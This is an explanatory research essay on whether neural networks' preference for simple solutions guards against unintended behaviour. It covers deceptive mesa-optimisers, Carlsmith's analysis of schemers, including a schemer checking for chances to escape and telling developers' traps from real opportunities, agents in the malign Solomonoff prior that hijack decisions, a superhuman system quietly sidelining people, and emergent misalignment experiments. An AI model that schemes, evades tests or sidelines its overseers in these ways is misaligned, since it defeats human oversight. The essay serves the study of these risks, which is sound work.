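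One can object that here, too, the task put the agent in the circuit, because it required the circuit to train something. Christiano found Hubinger's argument reasonably convincing, but later asked whether the search for small circuits is ever responsible for deception or is always an "innocent bystander". If it is never responsible, developers might be able to get the circuit to search in the same safe way. Christiano imagined a person judging a long-range forecast that they cannot check directly. The forecast comes from a model that the circuit found by an unsafe search, and the main evidence for it is that the model did well on a small set of problems. If a safe search could find a model that did equally well, a judge who understood the reasons for searching safely would trust that model's forecasts more. The judge's ratings would then push the circuit towards safe searches. Christiano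 said it was totally unclear whether this would work.

Hubinger's construction therefore shows that, if his assumptions hold, small size does not guarantee safety. It gives no estimate of how often the smallest circuit would be deceptive.

### Length against time

Circuit size is only one way to measure complexity, and other measures can favour very different programs. Suppose a system must answer a fixed list of questions. One program stores the answers in a 10,000-bit table and looks up each answer in one step. Another is only 500 bits long but takes 1,000 steps to search for each answer.

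| What the penalty counts | Table | Search | Lower penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in bits | 10,000 | 500 | Search |
| Length plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps | 10,000 | about 510 | Search |
| Length plus 1 bit per step | 10,001 | 1,500 | Search |
| Length plus 20 bits per step | 10,020 | 20,500 | Table |

The logarithm makes little difference because doubling the running time adds only one bit. If the penalty instead applies to every step, the table has the lower total once the penalty exceeds about 9.5 bits per step. The result also depends on the number of questions. If the list grew until the table needed 30,000 bits, and the search program stayed the same, even a penalty of 20 bits per step would favour the search, with a total of 20,500 bits against 30,020 for the table. This is the reasoning behind Hubinger's claim that learning beats storage when there are enough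 tasks.

A circuit's size depends on how much it stores and how much it computes. In a circuit without loops, a calculation that repeats 1,000 times needs 1,000 copies of its gates. If storing a bit takes one gate, the table needs about 10,000 gates. The search needs 5,000 gates if each step takes five, but 20,000 if each step takes 20. So the smallest circuit, the shortest program and the fastest program for the same task can all be different.

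The table has no aims but is useless for any question not on the list. The search program can answer new questions, and its answers depend on what it searches for. A penalty that removes search may therefore remove some of the generality that developers want.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, examine when training produces a learned optimiser (their term is "mesa-optimizer"), a trained system that itself searches for actions that score well on some internal objective. They expect penalties on description length to favour such systems. For example, a list of every turn in one long, complicated maze may take more bits than a general method for solving mazes. A process that selects for short programs might therefore produce a system that can solve any maze, even if it trained on only one. They expect a penalty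 on running time to have the opposite effect, because training would then do more of the work in advance and store the results as rules of thumb. They also conjecture that the smallest circuit for a problem can't be a learned optimiser. Hubinger's construction, published about three months later, gives a reason to doubt this conjecture.

Varied tasks also favour learned optimisers, and Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to explain why. They measure optimisation in bits, each of which halves the number of candidate policies. Training has *P* bits to spend and must prepare the system for *N* kinds of situation that each need a different policy. It can spend *f(x)* bits on producing a system that does *x* bits of searching for itself, then divide the rest among the *N* kinds of situation. The total for each is

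*(P − f(x))/N + x*

Suppose that *P* = 10,000 and *f(x)* = *x²*. With ten kinds of situation, the best choice is *x* = 5, so search provides only 5 of about 1,000 bits for each situation. With 1,000 kinds, the best choice is to put everything into search, which provides 100 bits for each situation, while tuning the system in advance would provide only 10. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model rests on many questionable assumptions, but it illustrates why a general system might need to search even if a narrow one does not.

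A learned optimiser is dangerous only if its objective differs from the intended one in a way that matters. Hubinger and colleagues call a time penalty a "double-edged sword" because it may make learned optimisers less common but make those that do arise more likely to pursue proxies that are quick to compute. For example, a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly reduces its chance of reproducing 20 years later. It is much quicker to dislike pain. A length penalty doesn't solve this problem either, because some wrong objectives are probably shorter than the right one. Hubinger and colleagues support these hypotheses with theoretical arguments, not experiments.

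### What a schemer saves and what it spends

The same trade-off between length and time applies to scheming. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of its simpler goal, based partly on rough estimates of both.

In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, Carlsmith considers a network with a trillion parameters. If it uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complicated as honesty, and represents at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes up at most about a million parameters. Leaving one out would save at most a millionth of the network's parameters. But a schemer needs the concept too, so it can leave out only the parameters that connect the concept to its motivation.

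That saving could be tiny if the network keeps its concepts in a numbered list and its goal is a pointer to one of them. Pointing to item 15 takes 4 bits and pointing to item 125,355 takes 17, a difference of 13 bits. Even with 2⁵⁰ concepts, a pointer needs only 50 bits. If each bit takes one parameter, a simpler goal would save at most about 50 of a network's trillion parameters. Carlsmith warns against relying on this picture because nobody knows whether networks store goals this way.

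Carlsmith also points out that strong selection for simple goals would have odd results. Suppose "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal for a system with a detailed model of the world. Training it to collect gold coins should then produce a schemer with the goal of maximising hydrogen, even though hydrogen played no part in its training. He is sceptical of such predictions. If concepts that matter in training are simpler to turn into goals, this also makes the intended goal simpler.

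To estimate the time lost to this extra reasoning, Carlsmith imagines a network that performs fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If it uses ten steps to decide that good performance serves its long-term goal, and does nothing else useful during them, it loses about 0.1% of its computation. The larger of his two estimates for the saving in parameters is 0.0001%. These percentages refer to different resources, so comparing them requires knowing how much each resource affects the outcome of training. The two effects would balance if saving a given share of the parameters mattered 1,000 times as much as saving the same share of the computation. Carlsmith sees no reason to expect this, but he thinks both effects could be too small to matter compared with factors such as when developers stop training.

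A schemer could avoid repeating its reasoning by deciding once to perform well and storing the conclusion. Carlsmith notes that training might then keep the conclusion and remove the goal that led to it, which would be a gradual version of the deletion Christiano described. Checking for a chance to escape is harder to do in advance, because the answer can change with each new situation. The check is also harder if developers set traps, since a schemer that wants to avoid detection has to distinguish a real opportunity from a test.

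### Agents inside the simplest predictors

Christiano was much less optimistic about penalties that count only length. His main example was Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers every possible program, weights each by length as in the earlier calculation, and predicts using those that have reproduced the data so far. No computer can carry it out in full, but because it ignores running time, it shows what an unlimited preference for short programs could lead to.

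Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post, which *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* discusses, that the weights themselves may be "malign". Mark Xu set out the argument in more detail in 2020, in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. It has these steps:

1. Some very short programs simulate whole universes. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. He estimates that the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and an instruction to read a certain cell might together take about 16 bytes, though he allows for anything from 10 to 1,000.
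2. Intelligent agents evolve in some of these universes and work out which cells a short program would probably read.
3. The agents simulate other universes, including ours, and look for places where someone is using Solomonoff induction to make an important decision.
4. They set the cells to match the data that the decision-maker has seen, so their program gains weight as a good predictor. When the decision comes, they change the output to serve their own aims.

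A program that faithfully simulates our universe may need many bits to specify which small part of it to read, such as one person's typing. The agents can choose their targets by reasoning, so their program doesn't need to specify them. Xu guesses that the agents would care about only one in a million to one in a billion universes, and about one in a thousand decisions. By concentrating on these cases, they could increase their weight there by a factor of a billion to a trillion, equivalent to shortening their program by 30 to 40 bits.

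Xu argues that a program which predicts correctly and then turns harmful need not be longer than one which continues to predict correctly, because the change does not require an added exception. The program consists only of the laws of a universe, a starting state and a place to read. The change in behaviour comes from the aims of the agents inside that universe, so it adds nothing to the length. The same reasoning applies to any short program that gives rise to an agent with a wrong goal, however strong the penalty on exceptions.

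A better reply is that Solomonoff induction, given enough data, predicts as well as the best program in any world that a computer could simulate. Agents that gave false predictions would lose their weight and soon their influence. Christiano responded that they could wait for an important decision on which feedback would come too late or not at all. The guarantee also fails in a world that contains the predictor itself or reacts to its predictions, as the real world would, and nobody can say how much data is enough.

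Another dispute concerns computing power. The agents have to understand the predictor well enough to influence it, although the predictor is also running the program that contains them, so they need a more efficient method of prediction than the predictor uses. A sceptic in the discussion of *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* said that the argument depends on a gap between the power required to use such a predictor and that required to understand it well enough to control it. The reply was that such gaps are common, because different methods of solving the same problem can vary greatly in efficiency.

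In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth reports that he has partly given up his view that the supposed attack is just sound reasoning. He had thought that if Solomonoff induction gives serious weight to being inside a simulation whose makers will interfere, then perhaps people should too.

Christiano himself considers the problem unlikely to matter much in realistic cases. A predictor that finds and runs an agent much more intelligent than its users is making poor use of its computing power, since the users could have had that intelligence themselves. Penalising running time would also disfavour these programs, but how much depends on the type of penalty. If a simulated universe runs for 10²⁰ steps, a penalty based on the logarithm of time adds only about 66 bits. A penalty of one bit per step adds 10²⁰ bits, more than any saving in program length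 could offset.

### Harmful generalisation without inner search

Even a penalty that removed every learned optimiser would leave some unintended behaviour. Matthew Barnett illustrates this with a simulated lunar lander that receives a reward for touching down on a landing pad. The pad is defined as the ground between two flags, but in training it is also always red. The lander could learn fixed rules that set its thrusters according to whether red ground is to the left, to the right or directly below. If the real pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, the lander will steer competently into the crater, although it has never compared possible actions or scored them against an objective.

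This is a thought experiment, and such a simple machine could do little damage. Barnett argued that the same design could become much more capable if its rules called complicated subroutines, such as one that proves theorems or one that finds the fastest route to Paris. Some of these subroutines might search, but the failure could still come from the rule that decides which one to use. Hubinger replied that this is just optimisation with an objective that varies from case to case, and that systems probably need search to become capable enough to pose a serious risk. He said he was quite uncertain about this.

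The disagreement matters for inspecting trained networks. Barnett worries that a tool designed to find both an explicit objective and a search for ways to achieve it could miss a system made of rules. Hubinger thinks such rules would be fairly easy to read, unless they depended on the results of the system's own optimisation.

A length or time penalty would not necessarily correct Barnett's lander. Finding red ground probably takes fewer bits and fewer steps than finding ground between two flags, so both penalties may favour the wrong rule. As with CoinRun, the most direct remedy would be to change the training data, here by including landing pads of other colours.

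## Whether neural networks favour simple solutions, and whether the intended one is simple

Developers train a neural network by adjusting its parameters until it makes few mistakes. They do not normally count bits or gates, so any complexity penalty must come from the network's design or the way training works. Such a penalty protects against unintended behaviour only if the intended solution is simpler than the unintended ones that fit the training data. There is good evidence that small networks favour simple solutions, but much less evidence that the solutions developers want are simple.

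### Memorising random labels

Standard image classifiers are large enough to memorise their training examples, so limited capacity cannot explain why they generalise. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) reports experiments that show this. In one, each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes such as frogs and trucks, was given a random label. A network with about 1.6 million parameters learned every label. It scored 9.78% on new photographs, about what guessing would achieve, compared with 85.75% when trained on the true labels with the same settings. On ImageNet, a collection with a thousand classes, another network learned 95.20% of about a million random labels.

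Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* parameters can fit any labels to *n* examples of *d* numbers each. For 50,000 photographs of 3,072 numbers each, that comes to 103,072 parameters, far fewer than their network had. Weight decay, a common training setting that penalises large parameters, did not explain the difference either. It raised accuracy on new photographs only from 85.75% to 86.03%, and the network could still memorise random labels with it switched on, although another design, AlexNet, could not.

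When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the networks memorised the wrong labels and still learned part of the real pattern. A network therefore has the capacity to learn a general rule and thousands of arbitrary exceptions to it. If training leaves out exceptions that the data does not require, limited capacity is not the reason.

Networks that memorise also behave differently from networks that have found a pattern. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 small networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with the same random labels, starting each network from different random values. After training, the networks agreed almost perfectly on the training photographs. On new photographs, they became more confident but disagreed more as training went on, and the label each network gave depended on its starting values. Twenty networks trained on the true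 labels continued to agree on new photographs.

When the data contains a pattern, training leads different networks to much the same function, even though vast numbers of other functions fit the data equally well. But that function may not be the intended one. For example, twenty CoinRun agents that had all learned to run to the right instead of to the coin would also agree with one another.

### A bias that exists before training

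Hubinger doubted that researchers understood a network's parameters well enough to count parameter settings instead of programs. Researchers had already begun to do this for very small networks. Each setting of the parameters produces one function, but many settings can produce the same function. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) argue that simple functions correspond to far more settings than complicated ones. A network with random parameters would then probably compute something simple, even before any training.

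Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this idea on networks that answer yes or no to a seven-bit input. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so any function can be written as a string of 128 ones and zeros, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) functions. They measured each function's complexity, *K*, with the Lempel-Ziv method, which estimates how much its string can be compressed by exploiting repeated patterns. A string of 128 zeros has a very low *K*, and the results of 128 coin tosses usually have a high one. Valle-Pérez and colleagues had used the same measure.

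Mingard and colleagues then drew 100 million random parameter settings and recorded which function each one produced. A function's probability fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its complexity in bits, so each extra bit roughly halved it. The idealised weighting of programs by description length has the same form.

The exact rate at which a function's probability falls with its complexity *K* matters because the number of functions with that complexity grows at about 2ᴷ. A probability that falls as 2^(−*K*) cancels this growth, which makes simple and complicated functions about equally likely as groups. If the bias were slightly weaker and the probability fell as 2^(−0.9*K*), the functions with a complexity of 100 would together be 2⁸ = 256 times as likely as those with a complexity of 20.

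To test whether this bias explains generalisation, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by starting training with larger random parameters, which makes complicated functions more likely in the type of network they used. They trained networks with strong and weak biases on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit such a training set, and a learner that picked one at random did no better than guessing. The strongly biased network did much better than the weakly biased one on simple targets, but all the learners did badly on very complicated ones.

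Even in the weakly biased network, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this wasn't enough to outweigh the huge number of complicated ones. A network can therefore generalise poorly even with a complexity penalty that seems enormous.

The same pattern appeared with photographs and handwritten digits, in networks with layers of 200 units and training sets of 5,000 and 1,000 images. Increasing the starting parameters made the networks generalise worse. For the digits, Mingard and colleagues also measured complexity by how densely the boundaries between answers are packed, and found that larger starting parameters made complicated functions more likely. But they could not calculate all the probabilities for these larger problems, though they had done so for the seven-bit inputs.

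For the seven-bit networks, the probability of each function under random parameters, combined with its fit to the data, predicted fairly well how complex the trained networks would be. The training algorithm therefore seems to matter less in these networks than how parameters map to functions. Mingard and colleagues expect this to change in large models such as GPT-4. They think the recent progress of such models probably owes much to biases that training introduces.

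### Reading complexity from the parameters

Nobody can write out a language model's answers to every possible input, so the method used for seven-bit networks will not work on large models. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory instead provides a measure based on the parameters, which is roughly how precise they need to be for a network to keep performing as well as it does.

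Suppose a network has only two parameters, *x* and *y*, and its loss exceeds the minimum by *x*² + *y*². The settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc with an area of πε, so dividing ε by 100 also divides the area by 100.

Now suppose that *y* makes no difference, so the extra loss is *x*². If both parameters must lie between −1 and 1, the settings with an extra loss below ε form a strip with an area of 4√ε. Dividing ε by 100 now divides the area by 10.

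In both cases the area is proportional to ε^λ, where λ is called the local learning coefficient. It is 1 for the disc and 1/2 for the strip. Each time the permitted loss halves, specifying a good enough setting takes λ more bits. The two networks have the same number of parameters, but the second counts as simpler because it needs less precision. If every parameter of a network matters independently, λ is half the number of parameters. Real networks have many directions in which the parameters can change with little effect, so their λ can be much lower.

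Researchers have begun to apply such measures to language models. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) compares estimates of λ for Pythia, a family of openly available language models, with how far one can compress the models, for instance by storing each parameter in fewer bits. The two are closely related, in some cases linearly.

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate the volume of the region of parameter space around a trained network in which its behaviour stays similar. A smaller volume means the network contains more information, and they find that a language model contains more information as it trains. They favour a "volume hypothesis", on which networks generalise mainly because simple functions occupy more of the parameter space and training is more likely to end up in larger regions.

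These measurements show that researchers can estimate a language model's complexity, but not that training produced a simpler model than the alternatives that fitted equally well. Mingard and colleagues could make that comparison in their tiny networks.

### How memorisation gives way to a general rule

Grokking, which Power and colleagues reported in 2021, shows in more detail how training can replace a complicated solution with a simple one. A typical task is addition with numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 = 37, and there are 113² = 12,769 possible sums. A small network that trains on some of these sums soon gets those right but does badly on the rest. If training continues for much longer, it starts to get the rest right too, although its accuracy on the training sums was already perfect.

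Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain this as a competition between two circuits, here meaning parts of a network that each work out an answer. One stores the training sums and the other carries out addition. Training minimises

*total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of the squared parameters)*

where α sets the strength of weight decay. Even when every answer is right, the prediction loss can still fall if the network becomes more confident. Greater confidence usually requires larger parameters, which weight decay penalises. A circuit is more efficient if it reaches the same confidence with smaller parameters.

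The network learns the memorising circuit first because it is quicker to learn. The general circuit develops slowly but is more efficient when there are enough training sums. Training can then lower the total loss by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorising one, which raises accuracy on new sums. Nanda and colleagues had already identified the general circuit, which adds numbers using trigonometry, and shown that it continues to grow long after the network gets all its training sums right.

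The theory predicts that the outcome depends on the amount of training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the memorising circuit's squared parameters must total 0.02 for each sum it stores, while the general circuit's must total 40 regardless of the number of sums. With 5,000 training sums, the memorising circuit's total is 100, so the general circuit has the lower total. With 500, the memorising circuit's total is only 10. The totals are equal at 2,000 sums, and changing α does not move this point because α multiplies both totals by the same factor.

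Varma and colleagues tested these predictions on one-layer versions of the transformer, the type of network used in language models. They isolated memorisation by training networks on sums with random answers. As the number of sums grew, these networks needed larger parameters to reach the same confidence, but networks that used the general method did not.

They then took a network that had learned all the sums and continued to train it on a small subset of them. Below a critical subset size, its accuracy on the other sums fell from near perfect to almost zero, and the strength of weight decay made no difference. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking, and also found it on several other tasks. They expected that some networks trained on subsets close to the critical size might end up with a mixture of the two circuits. At least 6 of 200 training runs clearly did, including one that finished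 with 83% accuracy on new sums.

Ungrokking is a problem for the free-safeguards argument. The network had already learned the correct general method, but lost it when trained further on a smaller set of sums, even though every sum was consistent with that method. With so few answers to store, memorising them had become more efficient. Learned principles may therefore be lost in further training that favours a more efficient alternative, even when nothing in the new data contradicts them.

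Varma and colleagues acknowledge that the account is incomplete. Grokking also occurs without weight decay, though more slowly, and they suspect that some other feature of training has a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues' image network also generalised well without weight decay. Varma and colleagues expect efficiency to matter in realistic systems too, but in those systems many circuits contribute to each answer, and memorising and general solutions may not be sharply divided.

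In later experiments, Attri and Guth found that their networks memorised each random label in fewer passes when there were more labels to memorise. Their fitted curve gives about 59 passes with 3,125 images and 36 with 50,000, so the networks were not simply storing each label separately. In 2025, Carroll and colleagues found that small transformers learning to continue patterns of numbers first approached the general solution, then moved to a memorising one with a higher estimated λ. Networks that favour simple solutions can therefore still move to a more complicated one when it fits the training data better.

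### When the simplest solution is a shortcut

In the addition task, the general rule was also the intended one. But in many tasks, a simple rule fits the training data and is not what the developers want. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut. For example, a network trained to recognise cows in photographs may learn to detect grass instead, because most of the cows are standing in fields.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias* (2020), Harshay Shah and colleagues joined images of handwritten digits to photographs of vehicles, so that either half of the combined picture was enough to identify its class. Networks trained on these pictures relied only on the digit, the simpler half. When the researchers randomised the digits, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing, even though the photographs still gave the answer. The preference for simplicity had worked as intended, since the training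 data did not require the networks to learn anything about the vehicles.

The intended rule may also contain a condition that a simpler rule leaves out. In one of the games that Rohin Shah and colleagues studied, an agent had to collect apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. The training games were short and full of monsters, so shields were about as useful as apples. In longer games, the agent went on collecting shields after all the monsters had gone. The developers wanted it to collect apples, and to collect shields only while there were monsters, but "collect apples and shields" is a simpler rule.

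For difficult problems, *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* reverses the usual advice to prefer simple solutions. If a problem took evolution millions of years to solve and has puzzled engineers for decades, a trivial solution is unlikely to exist. Something that looks like one probably relies on a superficial feature of the data. Good test results don't rule this out, because the test data often contains the same shortcut. The method uses a deliberately weak network to detect shortcuts, because a weak network's success at a hard task suggests that a shortcut is present.

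This advice would be wrong for addition, where the right answer has a simple rule. It also doesn't help decide which complicated solution to trust. But it shows how much the free-safeguards argument depends on the task. Mingard and colleagues' strongly biased networks most often settled on a function simpler than the target, even though the target was a simple mathematical rule with no human intentions to misread.

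### A rough version of human values

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that favouring simple solutions is a particular problem when networks are meant to learn human values. Acting on those values may require accurately representing many rules, special cases and subtle moral distinctions, whereas a heuristic that complies with the developers' specification on most training inputs may need far fewer effective parameters. They also claim that training might find the heuristic even when the data distinguishes it from the intended solution and the intended solution scores better.

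Singular learning theory makes this claim precise for a learner that follows the rules of probability exactly. Let *u* be the simple heuristic and *v* the intended solution, with average training losses *ℓᵤ* and *ℓᵥ* and learning coefficients *λᵤ* and *λᵥ*. After *n* training examples, and leaving out smaller terms,

*ln(odds of u against v) = (λᵥ − λᵤ) ln n − (ℓᵤ − ℓᵥ) n*

The advantage of simplicity grows with the logarithm of *n*, while the disadvantage of a poorer fit grows in proportion to *n*. The better-fitting solution therefore becomes more probable eventually, but this can take a lot of data. If the intended solution's λ is higher by 100 and its loss is lower by 0.01, the heuristic remains more probable until there are about 117,000 examples. If the situations where the two differ are rarer and the difference in loss is only 0.0001, the threshold rises to about 16.6 million examples.

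When both solutions do equally well in training, as in CoinRun, the second term is zero. More data of the same kind then makes the simpler solution steadily more probable. This is a worse result than that of the calculation with program lengths, where such data left the odds unchanged.

The formula holds for large *n* under certain technical conditions, and real training does not follow the rules of probability exactly. The transformers that Carroll and colleagues studied moved from a simple solution to a more complicated one, as the theory suggests, but the simple solution was the one that generalised. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues present a position and report no experiments of their own. Their formula shows how a preference for simplicity *could* defeat good training data, but whether it does depends on λ for a system with human values and for one with a heuristic that imitates them,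 which they do not estimate.

Their concern extends to compression after training. Developers often compress a model so that it can run on a phone or a robot, which tends to reduce its complexity at some loss of performance. If the subtler parts of good behaviour need the most precision to store, compression might remove them first.

Some unwanted patterns may also be simple because they are true. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues discuss a superhuman system that learns from its data that people make worse decisions than it does. The system might gradually sideline people without openly contradicting them. A complexity penalty would not protect against this, because the pattern would help the system predict the world.

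### The cost of pointing at what people want

This case against simplicity is strongest if training has to build human values from nothing. One reply is that large language models already have some representation of what people want, because they have learned to predict human writing. Later training then only has to connect that representation to the model's behaviour, which takes a pointer to it instead of a full description. If concepts are pictured as a numbered list, as Carlsmith does, the pointer might be a few dozen bits long.

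*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* by Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) comes closest to measuring this complexity, though it concerns ordinary tasks and not values. They define the complexity of a task, for a given model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score. The program can use the model's parameters, which don't count towards its length. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so they looked for short ones. Their programs contained compressed instructions and examples, compressed data for fine-tuning, or a small set of extra parameters. They did not count the code of standard software libraries.

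The programs were short. Before adaptation, three language models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters all scored below 30% on a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about the length of a paragraph of text, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. For the seven-billion-parameter model, a program of 3,992 bits raised the score for English-to-French translation from 22.63 to 34.43 on a standard scale. The information came from the earlier training on text. After adaptation, a seven-billion-parameter model with random parameters scored at most 1.1% on the mathematics problems, compared with 67.6% for the model that had trained on text.

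This partly supports the reply. An ability that would take a very long program to write from scratch can take only a short one to draw out of a language model, and the same could be true of the ability to act as people intend. But better performance required much longer programs. The 32-billion-parameter model needed about 1.2 million bits to get from 72.2% to 78.4%, some 275 times as many as it took to reach 72.2%. For the smallest model, performance on the mathematics problems levelled off only with programs of about 50 billion bits.

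A short pointer may therefore be enough for a rough version of a task but not for a close match. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues fear the same is true of human values. The comparison is loose, since the remaining mathematical mistakes may be plain errors unrelated to wrong goals. There may also be shorter programs that nobody has found.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that further training by the models' developers greatly shortened the programs needed to perform well, and that programs longer than about 10,000 bits then improved performance little. The training had in effect moved the necessary information into the parameters. It had also included data for the mathematics and instruction-following tests, which may account for some of the improvement.

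The same method would be hard to apply to human intentions because it requires a score for every answer. A program can check a sum or compare a translation with a reference, but no comparable check exists for whether an action is what people would want on reflection. If researchers used human ratings as the score, they would measure how many bits it takes to please the raters.

The reply also depends on the pointer to human intentions being simple compared with the alternatives, such as a pointer to the raters' approval. Suppose it takes 20 bits to point to what people want and 17 to point to what raters will approve of. If each extra bit halves an aim's probability, the second aim is eight times as likely until the training data distinguishes between them. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that their measure could also quantify how much easier a model makes an unsafe task. Fine-tuning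 experiments have already found that broad misalignment can be easier for a language model to learn than the narrow misbehaviour in its training examples.

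## Whether intended and unintended behaviour come from the same learned features

The shared-source premise is that the same parts of a network's learned solution produce both the behaviour developers want and the behaviour they don't. A preference for simple solutions affects which solution the network learns, but it doesn't show whether this premise is true. Researchers could test something close to the premise on image classifiers, because they could edit the training pictures and measure what a network learned from them.

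### Correct answers from invisible patterns

An attacker can make a network label a photograph of a dog "cat" by adding a faint, carefully chosen pattern that people do not notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such errors come from patterns that also help the network classify ordinary pictures, whereas earlier explanations tended to treat them as aberrations.

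"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if *y* × *f(x)* is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker alters every picture, within a fixed limit, to make *y* × *f(x)* as low as possible. To use invented numbers, a feature that responds to ears might average 0.8 and fall only to 0.7 under attack, while one that responds to a faint texture might average 0.5 and fall to −1, so that it points to the wrong class. Ordinary training uses both features because both improve the score on unaltered pictures.

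Ilyas and colleagues then built a training set in which only the fragile features matched the labels:

1. They trained an ordinary network on photographs from CIFAR-10.
2. For each training photograph, they chose a new class and altered the picture slightly until the network assigned it to that class.
3. They labelled the altered picture with the new class. To a person, the result might be a photograph of a dog labelled "cat".
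4. They trained a new network on these pictures alone, then tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

With randomly chosen new classes, the new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original pictures. In a harder version, the new class followed a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a cat. A network that learned from the ears and tails in those pictures would call every real dog a cat, but the new network still scored 43.7%. On a restricted version of ImageNet, the network scored 87.9% with random classes and 64.4% with the fixed rule, compared with 96.6% for ordinary training.

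The invisible alterations must therefore have contained real information about the classes. A texture that makes the network label a dog photograph "cat" also occurs in photographs of cats, so the network reaches its wrong answer by a method that often gives right ones. Developers can still reduce this source of error by changing the training data. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the pictures to contain mainly the features that an attack-resistant network relied on, and a network trained on them in the ordinary way did well on both ordinary and attacked pictures. Such a network gives up some patterns that help to predict the class, so resistance to attack can conflict with accuracy, though Ilyas and colleagues show that this doesn't happen in every setting.

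Some adversarial examples have a different cause. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that could not teach a new network to classify ordinary pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such errors "adversarial bugs", which are specific to one set of parameters. The shared-source premise fails for them. However, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many fragile features respond to small parts of things that people also recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Developers would find it harder to remove these features without losing something useful.

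### Interference between crowded features

A later explanation attributes adversarial examples to how networks store features. A layer with *n* units has only *n* fully independent directions, but a network can store many more features in it if their directions overlap. This arrangement, called superposition, works because few features are active at once. However, it causes interference, since each active feature slightly activates the features it overlaps with. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that attackers exploit this interference.

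Suppose a network's "cat" feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 other features. An ordinary dog photograph might fully activate two of them, which adds 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 to "cat". The network can learn to ignore "cat" activations below, say, 0.5. But an attacker who activates all 50 features by just 0.2 each adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1, well above the threshold. None of the 50 features is faulty, and each may be useful for other pictures.

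Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on tiny networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. They increased superposition by making each feature rarer, and the networks generally became easier to attack. Training the networks to resist attacks also reduced superposition. The evidence from ResNet18, a standard image classifier, is less direct because researchers cannot set its level of superposition. Pictures altered by the stronger of two attacks activated about 2.8 times as many features in its last stage as unaltered pictures did. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that evidence about superposition in trained networks relies on indirect measurements.

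This account can also explain the relabelled photographs. If an attack works by activating many useful features at once, a new network can learn something useful from it. But the account also implies that removing the errors would make a network less capable, because it would have to store fewer features to avoid interference. Gorton and Lewis conclude that if superposition is the primary cause of adversarial examples, this trade-off is "fundamental and unavoidable", but they have not shown that it is the primary cause. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also leaves open whether networks only suppress interference or use some of it.

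Mistaking a dog for a cat is a plain error, so it reveals little about whether a system's aims come from the same source as its useful behaviour. Language models provide better evidence on this question.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, praising dictators and recommending crimes. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rate of malicious answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 preregistered questions.

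Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same flawed code, but with requests that presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code alone did not cause it. The model seems to have responded to what the answers implied about the assistant that wrote them.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI. They wrote sets of correct and incorrect answers on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on each. Only the incorrect sets made it broadly misaligned. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. A version of GPT-4o without safety training changed in much the same way, so the loss of that training can't fully explain the effect.

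Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, with reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded bad answers. A reward is a single number, which contains much less information than a written answer, but the model still became broadly misaligned in many of the tests. They took this as a sign that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

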